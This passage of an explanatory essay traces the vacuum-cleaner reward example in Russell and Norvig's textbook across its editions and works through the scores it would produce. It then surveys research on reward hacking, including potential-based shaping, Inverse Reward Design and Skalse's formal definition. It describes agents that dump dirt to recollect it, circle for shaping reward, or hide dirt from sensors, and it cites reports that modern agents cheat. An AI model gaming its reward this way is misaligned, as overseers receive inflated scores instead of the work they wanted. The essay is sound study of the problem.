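# The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt: Russell and Norvig's example of rewarding the wrong measure

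## What does the textbook say, and how has the passage changed since 1995?

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (2021) use an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate rewarding a machine for the wrong thing. Its designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can get the best possible score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor, which leaves the floor dirty for much of the shift.

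Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Norvig has long worked at Google. Their textbook first came out in 1995. By the fourth edition, the latest that its publisher, Pearson, lists, the book's website named more than 1,400 schools that had used it, so a great many AI students have read the vacuum cleaner example in chapter 2. Writers on AI safety later used the example too. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig put the warning in a footnote, and the robot cheated in a way other than dumping its dirt.

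### The vocabulary and the toy world

The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. People, robots, and programs that read files and send network packets are all agents. A performance measure is an outside standard for scoring the agent's success. A rational agent picks, at each moment, the action expected to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designer built in.

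What counts as rational therefore depends on four things: the measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions it can take, and what it has perceived. The designer's intentions are not among them, so a rational agent, as the book defines it, will maximize the measure even if the measure poorly reflects what the designer wanted.

Russell and Norvig apply these ideas to the vacuum world, a toy environment of squares that are either clean or dirty. In the recent editions, the basic version has two squares, A and B. The agent perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The 1995 version is a larger grid with walls and furniture.

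### The footnote of 1995

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995, p. 32) introduce performance measures with an agent whose job is to vacuum a dirty floor. They offer some increasingly ambitious measures. One is the amount of dirt cleaned up in a single eight-hour shift. Another also takes account of electricity and noise. A third gives the highest marks to an agent that cleans quietly and efficiently and still "finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend".

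In a footnote to the windsurfing joke, Russell and Norvig warn anyone who sets a performance measure that "you often get what you ask for." If the measure is the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent is bound to bring in "a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score.

This agent needs a supply of dirt from outside because it never empties its own bag, and it cheats once a day, before the real work starts. The agent in the later editions needs only the dirt it has already collected, which it can dump and clean up again as often as the shift allows.

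Later versions of the passage leave out the remark that ends the footnote, and without it the designer looks merely careless. Russell and Norvig write that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that determining this is harder than weighing the dirt. That explains why a sensible person would choose the bad measure, since somebody would have to keep inspecting the floor to score how clean it is.

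Russell and Norvig go on to use the measure they warned about. On p. 48 they describe a program that runs agents in a simulated environment and scores them, and their sample measure for a vacuum-cleaning agent is the total dirt cleaned in a shift. The excuse about weighing does not hold here, because the simulator passes the complete state of the environment to the scoring function at every step, so counting clean squares would have been about as easy as counting dirt.

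Exercise 2.5, on p. 51, asks students to build such a simulator. The authors state the goal as cleaning up and going home, and turn it into points as follows:

- plus 100 for each piece of dirt vacuumed up
- minus 1 for each action taken
- minus 1,000 if the agent is not in its home location when it turns itself off

The points for one piece of dirt thus offset the penalty for a hundred actions, and finishing away from home cancels the points for ten pieces. A Lisp program from the 1990s, *The Vacuum World*, has the same scoring rule.

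The exercise is less of a mistake than it looks next to the footnote. The agent has five actions (go forward, turn right, turn left, suck up dirt, turn off), none of which puts dirt down or brings it in from outside, and the exercise describes no other way for new dirt to arrive. The amount of dirt collected therefore equals the amount removed from the floor, so rewarding one is as good as rewarding the other. This depends on the list of actions, not the scoring. If a student added a sixth action, "empty the bag", and kept the same scoring, the agent could earn more points by dumping dirt and sucking it up again, which is the problem in the footnote.

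### From bringing dirt in to dumping it

By the third edition (2010), the warning has moved into the main text. The second chapter is still called *Intelligent Agents*, and on p. 37 Russell and Norvig write that devising a performance measure is "not as easy as it sounds". As in 1995, they propose measuring the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift. In the new version, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor, cleans it up again, "and so on".

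The description of the agent that finds the trick also changed, from "some clever agent" in 1995 to "a rational agent" in 2010. The earlier wording makes the trouble sound like a matter of cunning. The later wording ties the example to the definition of a rational agent a few paragraphs later. Under that definition, an agent that has this measure and is able to dump its dirt should do so.

The third edition also gives a more concrete remedy. In the footnote, Russell and Norvig wrote only that the designer really wants to know how clean the floor is. The third edition has a formula that awards one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. A measure can be called event-based if it rewards something happening, such as dirt going up the nozzle, and state-based if it rewards how things are, such as a square being clean. Russell and Norvig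 advise replacing an event-based measure with a state-based one. On the next page they do this themselves, scoring a simple two-square agent by clean squares over a lifetime of 1,000 time steps.

Russell and Norvig conclude from the example that it is better to design performance measures "according to what one actually wants in ..." than according to how one thinks the agent should behave. The rule is easy to misread because "clean up dirt" sounds like a thing one wants in the environment, when it actually describes the agent's behavior. The designer wants a clean floor, and rewards the agent for sucking up dirt on the guess that this will produce one. The guess is right as long as the agent doesn't dump the dirt back onto the floor.

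Russell and Norvig say that they are considering the vacuum agent "from the preceding section", but that agent cannot dump anything. Its only available actions, listed on p. 38, are Left, Right and Suck. Anyone who wants to reproduce the behavior has to add a dumping action first.

The dumping version of the agent first appeared between 1995 and 2010, but exactly when is uncertain. The obvious candidate is the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, from 2003, though this is unconfirmed. Russell and Norvig report in its preface that they significantly rewrote every chapter, and the table of contents lists a subsection called "Performance measures" in chapter 2. There is also indirect evidence in Patrick Lanigan's homework code for a course called CS 1573, which simulates the vacuum world "pictured in figure 2.2 on page 34" of the textbook. Lanigan was presumably using the second edition,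 because Figure 2.2 in the first is about computing square roots and the vacuum world in the third is on p. 36. His code awards points for each clean square at each time step, so the state-based remedy was probably in the book by 2003. The code doesn't show whether the second edition also included dumping, so the safe citation for the dumping agent is p. 37 of the third edition.

### Wiener and King Midas

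The example is almost word for word the same in the fourth edition. The main change is a few words added to the general rule, which now refers to what one wants "to be achieved in the environment". The passage is in section 2.2.1, but its page number varies between printings. Section 2.2 begins on p. 39 of the US edition, while a reader's notes on the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, put the general rule on p. 57, apparently of the Global Edition.

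The text around the example has changed a good deal. Russell and Norvig now introduce it with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They quote more of the warning on p. 33, in a section on the risks and benefits of AI, but leave out some important words.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discusses machines that people cannot interfere with once they have started them, "because the action is so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to step in before it is over. He says we had better be sure that the purpose in such a machine is the one we desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His worry is about a wrong purpose in a machine that nobody can stop. The vacuum cleaner also has the wrong purpose, but its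 owner can switch it off.

Wiener's bottle factory example is closer to the vacuum cleaner than the famous sentence is. He writes that if someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt from an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is scored on bottles made and the robot on dirt collected, and both scores keep rising after the work has stopped being useful to the owner. The factory's score rises through normal production, without a trick like dumping dirt to collect it again.

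The other new framing is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food, his drink and his family. On p. 33 Russell and Norvig use the name "King Midas problem" for getting what one literally asked for, and at the end of section 2.2.1 they apply it to performance measures, where we might put the wrong purpose into the machine. The comparison fits the vacuum cleaner well in that both wishes are granted to the letter. But Midas suffers a side effect of a wish he did want granted, whereas the vacuum cleaner's owner never gets a clean floor, or not for long.

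The fourth edition adds most to the third in discussing what to do about a wrong performance measure. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that for most of the book they will assume the measure "can be specified correctly". In chapter 1 they call this the standard model, in which people supply a fully specified objective and the machine optimizes it. They think it is probably the wrong model in the long run. They point out that in a laboratory, people can easily fix a bad objective by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again, but they can't do this once a capable system is at work in the world. In section 2.2.1 they add a more ordinary difficulty, that copies of one program will belong to many users and no designer can anticipate what each of them prefers.

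Russell and Norvig propose agents that start out uncertain about the true performance measure and learn more about it over time. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from watching people and defer to human control. They don't apply the idea to the vacuum cleaner, but a robot that thinks its owner may want a clean floor, rather than a large total of dirt collected, would have a reason to ask before emptying its bag on the carpet.

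Making the agent uncertain about what its owner wants is a different remedy from awarding one point per clean square. To rewrite the measure, the designer has to see the loophole, which is obvious in the textbook because Russell and Norvig have just described it. An uncertain agent is meant to help when nobody has seen the loophole. Whether it would help depends on its having some idea of what the owner wants and learning the right lesson from what the owner does. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that people may not have consistent preferences and that people's choices are a complicated guide to what they prefer. They also admit that almost all the technical material in the edition still belongs to the standard model.

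| Edition | Where the warning stands | How the agent cheats | What the authors suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1995) | Footnote, p. 32 | Brings in a load of dirt each morning and cleans it up | Measure how clean the floor is, though this is harder than weighing dirt |
| Second (2003) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably points for clean squares at each time step |
| Third (2010) | Main text, p. 37 | Cleans up the dirt, dumps it, cleans it up again | One point per clean square per time step |
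| Fourth (copyright 2021) | Main text, section 2.2.1 | Same as in 2010 | Same as in 2010, plus agents that are uncertain about the true measure |

### Letting the agent grade itself

Near the vacuum cleaner example, the early editions contain a separate warning against letting an agent judge itself. In 1995 Russell and Norvig consider asking the agent how happy it is with its own performance, but say that some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. People are notorious for deciding, after they fail to get something, that they never really wanted it. Russell and Norvig conclude that outside observers should set the standard.

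In 1995, Russell and Norvig objected to letting an agent grade itself because its answers would be unreliable. Their argument in the third edition (2010) is sharper, because it makes self-delusion the agent's best strategy. The performance measure there evaluates a sequence of environment states, and they stress that they don't mean the agent's states. If success depended on the agent's own opinion, the agent could achieve "perfect rationality" simply by deluding itself that it had done perfectly.

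Self-grading and dumping are different failures, and defining the measure over environment states, as the third edition does, prevents only the first. A self-deluding vacuum cleaner can score well without moving. One that dumps its dirt really does clean, and its score is accurate. A measure that rewards each change of a square from dirty to clean still fits the definition, because those changes can be counted from the sequence of environment states.

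Section 2.2.1 of the fourth edition no longer includes the self-delusion warning. Instead, Russell and Norvig explain that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, and that the performance measure is, "initially at least", in the mind of the designer or the users. This fits the new emphasis on the gap between what people have in mind and what ends up in the machine.

### The same average, two different floors

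Russell and Norvig acknowledge in both the third and fourth editions that even a measure that rewards clean squares doesn't settle how an agent should clean. Awarding one point per clean square per time step measures average cleanliness over time, and two agents can reach the same average in very different ways. One might do a mediocre job all the time, while the other cleans energetically and then takes long breaks.

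Suppose a floor has ten squares and the shift lasts 100 time steps. One agent keeps five squares clean throughout and earns 5 × 100 = 500 points. Another keeps all ten clean for 50 steps, then rests while every square is dirty, and earns 10 × 50 = 500 points. The measure ranks them equally, but a person living in the house might prefer one of them. Their preference could depend on whether they cared more about never having a filthy floor or about having a spotless one when guests came.

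A designer who prefers one agent's behavior can choose a formula that favors it. Awarding the square root of the number of clean squares at each step gives the steady agent about 224 points and the other about 158. Awarding the square of the number gives them 2,500 and 5,000. The general rule is to score what one wants in the environment, but that doesn't help a designer who hasn't decided what they want.

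Russell and Norvig joke that this might seem "a fine point of janitorial science", then say it is a deep philosophical question. They ask whether a reckless life of highs and lows is better than a safe and humdrum one, and whether an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty is better than one where some live in plenty while others are very poor. They leave these questions as an exercise for the reader.

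## Why does dumping dirt score so well, and which measures prevent it?

Russell and Norvig don't calculate how well dumping dirt scores, but we can by slightly extending their toy world. Squares A and B each start with one unit of dirt, and the agent starts at A. It acts for 1,000 steps, the lifetime Russell and Norvig use in the third edition, and an observer scores it after each step. The agent has the textbook's actions plus Dump, which empties its bag onto the square where it is standing. Suck picks up all the dirt on the square, and no new dirt appears on its own.

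A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Both policies here start with Suck, Right, Suck. The honest policy then does nothing for the remaining 997 steps, while the dumping policy alternates Dump and Suck.

### Scoring the two policies

Suppose first that the agent gets one point for each unit of dirt it sucks up. The honest agent gets a point at step 1 and another at step 3, and then there is no more dirt to collect. Its total is 2. The dumping agent also has 2 points after step 3, with both units in its bag. Its other 997 steps consist of 499 Dumps and 498 Sucks, and each Suck recovers both units:

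2 + (498 × 2) = 998

Now give one point per clean square after each step. The honest agent has one clean square after steps 1 and 2, and two after each of the other 998 steps:

1 + 1 + (998 × 2) = 1,998

The dumping agent gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points from the first three steps. After that, one square is clean following each Dump and two following each Suck:

4 + (499 × 1) + (498 × 2) = 1,499

The gap between them is 499 points, one for each Dump. Lanigan's homework code also scores the floor after the agent has acted. Scoring before each action would lower each total by a point or two and change nothing else.

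A third possible measure counts the dirt the agent sucks up and subtracts whatever it dumps. The agent that never dumps still scores 2. The dumping agent sucks up 998 units and dumps 499 × 2 = 998, so it scores 0.

The agent in the 1995 footnote brings dirt in from outside. This can be modeled by replacing Dump with two actions, Fetch (bring in one unit) and Drop (put it on the floor). After cleaning both squares, the agent repeats Fetch, Drop, Suck. It has time for 332 full cycles and one last Fetch, so it sucks up 2 + 332 = 334 units. Under the clean-square measure, the initial cleaning earns 4 points, each cycle earns 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the last Fetch earns 2, for a total of 4 + (332 × 5) + 2 = 1,666.

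| Policy | Per unit sucked up | Per clean square per step | Units sucked up minus units dumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1,998 | 2 |
| Dumping | 998 | 1,499 | 0 |
| Fetching from outside | 334 | 1,666 | 2 if Drop counts as dumping, 334 if not |

The fetching agent sucks up less dirt than the dumping agent only because it carries one unit at a time. Russell and Norvig's agent brings in "a load". If a load were ten units, the fetching agent would suck up 2 + (332 × 10) = 3,322 units, far more than the dumping agent, and its score for clean squares would still be 1,666.

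### Loops that pay

Dump followed by Suck leaves the world as it was, with a clean floor and two units in the bag, but adds 2 points to the agent's score. The agent can repeat this pair of actions until the shift ends. At one action per second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps, and the dumping agent would score 28,798, compared with 2 for the agent that never dumps.

In general, a measure is open to this exploit when some loop of actions returns the world to the same state and scores more than doing nothing for the same number of steps. The comparison with doing nothing matters for measures that award points at every step. Under the clean-square measure, Dump and Suck together earn 1 + 2 = 3 points, but doing nothing for two steps on a clean floor earns 4, so each loop loses a point. The fetching cycle fits the condition more loosely, since each cycle leaves less dirt outside and more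 in the bag. It works as a loop only if the supply outside is practically endless and the bag never fills up.

One obvious fix is to penalize dumping. A slide in the University of Washington's *Agents and environments* suggests a large penalty for dumping and a small one for moving. The penalty for moving doesn't affect the loop, because the agent dumps and sucks without leaving the square. The penalty for dumping works if it is large enough, which depends on how much dirt is in the bag. In the example, 3 points per Dump is enough, since the loop earns only 2. An agent with ten units in its bag would still gain 7 points each time. Deducting one point for each unit dumped avoids the problem, because the penalty grows with the amount of dirt.

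Even subtracting dumped dirt from the score gives the agent no reason to keep the floor clean during the shift. The agent can collect slightly more dirt than the dumping policy in the table does by carrying the first unit to B and dumping it there before cleaning B. It then sucks up 1 + (499 × 2) = 999 units in total, dumps 997 and finishes on a Suck. Its net score is 2, the same as the honest agent's. The net score in effect compares the floor at the start with the floor at the end, so an agent loses nothing by making a mess all day and tidying up at the last moment. A small penalty for every action would break the tie. The clean-square measure doesn't need one, because it gives this agent 1,499 points and the honest agent 1,998.

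### Bonuses that cannot be farmed

Designers have a sensible reason for rewarding the amount of dirt sucked up. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the program may take a long time to get any. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping.

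Adding a bonus can spoil a good measure. Suppose the designer keeps one point per clean square per step, and adds a point for each unit of dirt sucked up to encourage cleaning. An agent that never dumps now scores 1,998 + 2 = 2,000, while the dumping agent scores 1,499 + 998 = 2,497. Each dumping cycle loses one point for the dirty square but earns two bonus points, so dumping raises the score whenever the bonus is more than about half a point per unit.

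Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. (This is the same Russell, four years after the footnote.) They start by assigning a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the world. When an action takes the world from state s to state s′, the agent gets a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the learner has to wait for it. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus to a reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so whichever action was best before is still best.

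For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be minus the number of units of dirt on the floor, and let γ = 1. Then the loop works out as follows:

- Dump takes Φ from 0 to −2, so F = −2 − 0 = −2.
- Suck takes Φ from −2 back to 0, so F = 0 − (−2) = +2.

The sum is zero. With γ = 1, the rewards around any loop sum to zero, however long it is, because each state's potential is added once and subtracted once. Dumping still gains nothing with discounting. If γ = 0.99, Dump loses 1.98 points and Suck earns 2, but the 2 points come a step later and are worth only 1.98 when the agent decides whether to dump.

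With γ = 1, this bonus equals the number of units sucked up minus the number dumped. It also removes the doubt about Drop in the table, because the agent loses a point for every unit that lands on the floor, whatever the action is called and wherever the dirt came from. Adding the bonus to the clean-square measure gives 1,998 + 2 = 2,000 for the agent that cleans and stops and 1,499 + 0 = 1,499 for the agent that dumps, so the first policy is still better.

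Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus without this form may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such bonuses.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. On each circuit it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

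Klassen reduces this to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point. Going back and forth forever then scores more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back, as a potential would, makes the round trip lose 2 points, the same as before the bonus was added.

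In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes the bicycle example with a bonus for staying balanced, but Randløv and Alstrøm themselves blame the reward for progress. Parr also describes a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. The robot can lose the ball without penalty and get points for winning it back, much as the vacuum cleaner can dump dirt without penalty and get points for cleaning it up.

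Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy the original reward favored, even a bad one, so it can't correct a flawed reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used it to help a simulated cleaner find its way around, but the agent still learned to hide dirt from its sensor because the original reward favored doing so.

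### What the 1990s code counts

The Lisp program *The Vacuum World* does not reward dumping, although a comment in it repeats the scoring rule from Exercise 2.5, which suggests that it would. The code below the comment awards 100 points for each piece of dirt now in the agent's bag, not for each piece sucked up. It then makes the exercise's deductions for steps and for being away from home.

The simulator that runs the program, Debian's *basic-env.lisp* (2002), overwrites the agent's score at every step, so the final score depends only on the final state. The pseudocode on p. 48 of the 1995 textbook instead passes the old scores to the scoring function, which can then keep a running total of dirt cleaned.

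If a programmer added a Dump action to the Lisp version, emptying the bag would take 100 points off the score for each piece of dirt, and sucking the dirt up again would at best restore them. The agent would also lose a point for every step it used. Nothing in the comments suggests that the programmers had dumping in mind, so their scoring probably protects against it by accident.

The agent would still gain points by importing dirt. Each cycle of Fetch, Drop and Suck adds a piece to the bag and takes three steps, for a gain of 97 points. Only the size of the bag limits the total. In *Algorithms for manipulating objects in a grid*, Norvig lets a new piece in only if the total size stays under 0.4, and each piece has size 0.01, so the bag holds about 39. The default room is an eight-by-eight grid with walls round the edge, which leaves 36 open squares. Each square except the starting one has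 a one-in-four chance of being dirty, so the agent can expect about nine pieces. It would have space for about 30 more, worth about 2,900 points, over three times what it could earn by cleaning the room.

The Lisp measure passes the test for loops because its score depends on what is in the bag, so going round in a circle gains nothing. It still rewards the behavior in the footnote, because a full bag does not mean the floor is clean. Counting the dirt left on the floor would have stopped both tricks.

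### Why the flaw depends on what the agent can do

Neither trick works in the Lisp program as it stands, because the simulator ignores every action except those in Exercise 2.5. The program is built on a more general grid world, *grid-env.lisp*, which lets an agent grab and release objects, but the vacuum world replaces that list of actions with its own. Release would not empty the bag anyway, since it only puts down something the agent has picked up with grab.

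The third edition's vacuum world, whose only actions are Left, Right and Suck, is just as safe, because Russell and Norvig also assume that clean squares stay clean. The "bad" measure has the safe form that Ng and colleagues described in that world, but loses it once the agent can put dirt down.

The measure isn't good even there, because it doesn't account for time. An agent that sits idle for 997 steps and then does Suck, Right, Suck gets the full 2 points. Under the clean-square measure, it would get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against 1,998 for an agent that started at once. Still, the 2-point measure gives the agent no reason to make the floor dirtier.

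This makes the flaw hard to find by testing. A designer could test the three-action robot in a thousand rooms, and each time the robot with the most points would also have removed the most dirt. If someone then added a way to empty the bag, which is a sensible improvement, the same measure would reward the robot for dumping dirt on the carpet.

A designer can sometimes remove the agent's ability to dump dirt. Osei's simulated cleaner can put down the dirt it carries only at a disposal bin, so it can't dump it on the floor. Other jobs require the agent to put things down elsewhere. In an exercise from the University of Washington's *LISP Drill and Agent Implementation* (1997), a "garbage agent" collects paper and garbage and takes them to the right bins. Students have to make it put down garbage when it finds paper, which is more valuable, so a ban on putting things down outside the bins would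 interfere with the task. The measure instead penalizes loose paper and garbage, wrong deposits and each step taken, and rewards putting things in the right bins. If the program awards points per deposit, an agent that can take paper out of a bin can earn more points by repeatedly removing it and putting it back. If the program counts what is in the bins at the end, the agent gains nothing by doing this.

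## How is the example used in work on reward misspecification and Goodhart's law?

Many students first meet the vacuum cleaner on a lecture slide that reduces the textbook's passage to two possible measures. One slide from George Mason University lists one point per square cleaned up, or one point per clean square per time step with one point deducted per move. Drake University's *Intelligent Agents and Environments* has the same pair and explains that the first depends on how much cleaning the agent does, and the second on how clean the environment is. It doesn't mention dumping, so students have to work out for themselves why rewarding the amount of cleaning is a mistake.

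Other lecturers describe the flaw explicitly. According to the University of Minnesota's *Rational Agents (Ch. 2)*, a rational agent told to "suck up the most dirt" would dump the dirt and suck it up again, which "will not lead to a clean floor". On the University of Washington slide, the answer to whether to award one point per square cleaned up is "Basically, but details matter", because the agent can dump dirt and clean repeatedly. Both sets of slides repeat an oversight in the textbook by not giving the agent an action for dumping dirt.

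The slides also tend to count squares cleaned instead of dirt collected. This reduces the reward for dumping but doesn't stop it. In the two-square world of the previous section, the dumping agent would score 500 instead of 998, and the agent that doesn't dump would still score 2.

### A robot that makes work for itself

Researchers use "proxy" to mean the quantity that a designer scores in place of the true objective, which is what the designer wants. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy and the true objective. Reward hacking is behavior that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective.

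*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems, all illustrated with a fictional robot that cleans offices. If its designer rewards it for cleaning up messes, the robot "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The textbook's vacuum cleaner does the same thing, but the paper's 170 references do not include the textbook. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thank Norvig, among others, for detailed feedback. They may have got the idea from him or his book, or they may have thought of it themselves.

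The uncredited version later appeared in another AI textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth. The book's section on reinforcement learning accidents, *Social Impact* (artint.info), summarizes the five problems and includes a cleaning robot that creates messes it can clean. Poole and Mackworth credit Amodei and colleagues.

Russell and Norvig also anticipated another of the five problems in their 1995 footnote, where they wrote that judging how clean a floor is takes more effort than weighing dirt. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. The designer knows the right objective, but evaluating it takes too much effort to do often, so the robot learns from a measure that is easier to evaluate.

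One of their suggested remedies is a cap on reward, and they note that a designer may need to cap the total rather than the reward per time step. For the vacuum cleaner, a cap on the total works. A cap of 1 point per step would still leave the dumping agent with 500 points, while a cap of 2 points in total would give it the same score as an agent that does not dump dirt. But to set that cap, the designer would have to know in advance how much dirt was on the floor.

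### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, cites the textbook's third edition for a vacuum cleaner that "ejects collected dust so that it can collect even more". The paper classes this example as reward hacking and King Midas as a negative side effect.

They propose that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and should trust that evidence only in the kind of environment the designer had in mind. The method has four steps:

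1. The designer writes a proxy reward with a particular training environment in mind.
2. The robot assumes that the designer chose the proxy fairly well for that environment. In symbols, P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V). Here V is how much true reward the robot would expect to earn in the training environment by following the proxy, and β is how good the robot takes the designer to be at writing rewards.
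3. Using Bayes' rule, the robot works backwards from the proxy to a probability for each reward function the designer might really have meant. If two candidates favor the same behavior in the training environment, the proxy gives the robot little reason to prefer either.
4. The robot draws a sample of these candidates and chooses the plan with the best worst-case score.

Doing step 3 exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One considers only a sample of proxies. The other treats the behavior the proxy produces as if the designer had demonstrated it, and infers the reward from that.

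The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the designer forgets that lava exists. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot is then placed on a new map that is 5% lava. They measured how often it ran into the lava.

In one version, the robot can recognize lava but has no information about how the designer would score it. In another, which imitates reward hacking, two sensors always agree during training, but on the new map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. In both versions, a robot that took the proxy literally went into the lava more often than one using the new method. In the second version, the robot using the new method headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

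The harder versions give the robot 50 numbers describing each square, with no label for the type of terrain. The method still helped, but every approach did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. The new method did worse because inferring the designer's reward was harder from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

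A vacuum cleaner could also face a situation its designer never tested. Suppose the designer tests it with only Left, Right and Suck, rewards it for each unit of dirt sucked up, and then sells a model that can also empty its bag. Dumping is like the lava, because the tests don't show how the designer would score it. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Both give a point per unit sucked up, but one adds 3 points for each unit dumped and the other deducts 3.

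The dumping policy sucks up 998 units and dumps 998, so it scores 3,992 under the first candidate and −1,996 under the second. The honest policy scores 2 under both. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −1,996 with 2 and keeps the dirt in its bag. A robot that averages the two candidates scores dumping at 998, the same as under the literal proxy, so it dumps. The robot therefore has to be cautious as well as uncertain about the reward.

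That caution may also make the robot refuse to empty its bag into the trash, which it has never done before either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer questions will be key to solving this problem.

The method must also be able to represent the difference between dumping and not dumping. If all the candidate rewards depend only on the amount of dirt sucked up, any candidate that fits the designer's choice will favor dumping.

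The method could backfire if Dump had been available in the training environment. It would assume that the designer roughly knew what behavior the proxy would produce there, and so treat the choice of proxy as evidence that the designer wanted dumping. It can protect against loopholes that appear after testing, but not against one already there that the designer missed.

### When can two measures come apart?

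Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose the first reward function counts dirt sucked up and the second counts clean squares at each step. Switching from the honest policy π to the dumping policy π′ raises the first score from 2 to 998 and lowers the second from 1,998 to 1,499, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

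Without the Dump action, the two measures still rank some policies in opposite orders. The late cleaner from the previous section, which idles until the last three steps, scores 2 for dirt and 4 for clean squares. An agent that cleans square A at once and never visits B scores 1 for dirt and 1,000 for clean squares.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues explains why examples are so easy to find. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score.

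The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and agree on a best and a worst policy. If the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, its expected score rises steadily with λ under both functions. Any other policy therefore scores the same as the mixture with λ = p under the first function and the mixture with λ = q under the second, for some p and q. If p and q differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one function and lower under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So p must equal q for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies the same way.

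Even the repaired measure from the previous section fails by this standard. That measure, units sucked up minus units dumped, gives the late cleaner 2 points and the dumping agent 0, while the clean-square measure gives them 4 and 1,499 respectively.

Unhackable proxies exist if the agent has only a finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot never prefers a set of rooms worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms.

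They admit their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, because a learning agent may never come across the policies that make the pair hackable. The late cleaner is a fairly harmless example, since an agent maximizing dirt collected has no reason to wait. Dumping is much more worrying because it earns 998 of the 999 points available under the proxy, so an agent is more likely to dump the harder it maximizes the proxy.

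Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies, limiting how hard the agent optimizes, or not relying on reward maximization at all, because a perfect proxy is so hard to write. Removing the vacuum cleaner's Dump action would limit its policies. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern AI agents often cheat.

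### Which kind of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers try to use it for control. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Amodei and colleagues give their own example of an office cleaning robot. The robot may normally use more bleach when it cleans more, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

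For the vacuum cleaner, the regularity can be written out exactly:

dirt sucked up = dirt there at the start + dirt added − dirt left at the end

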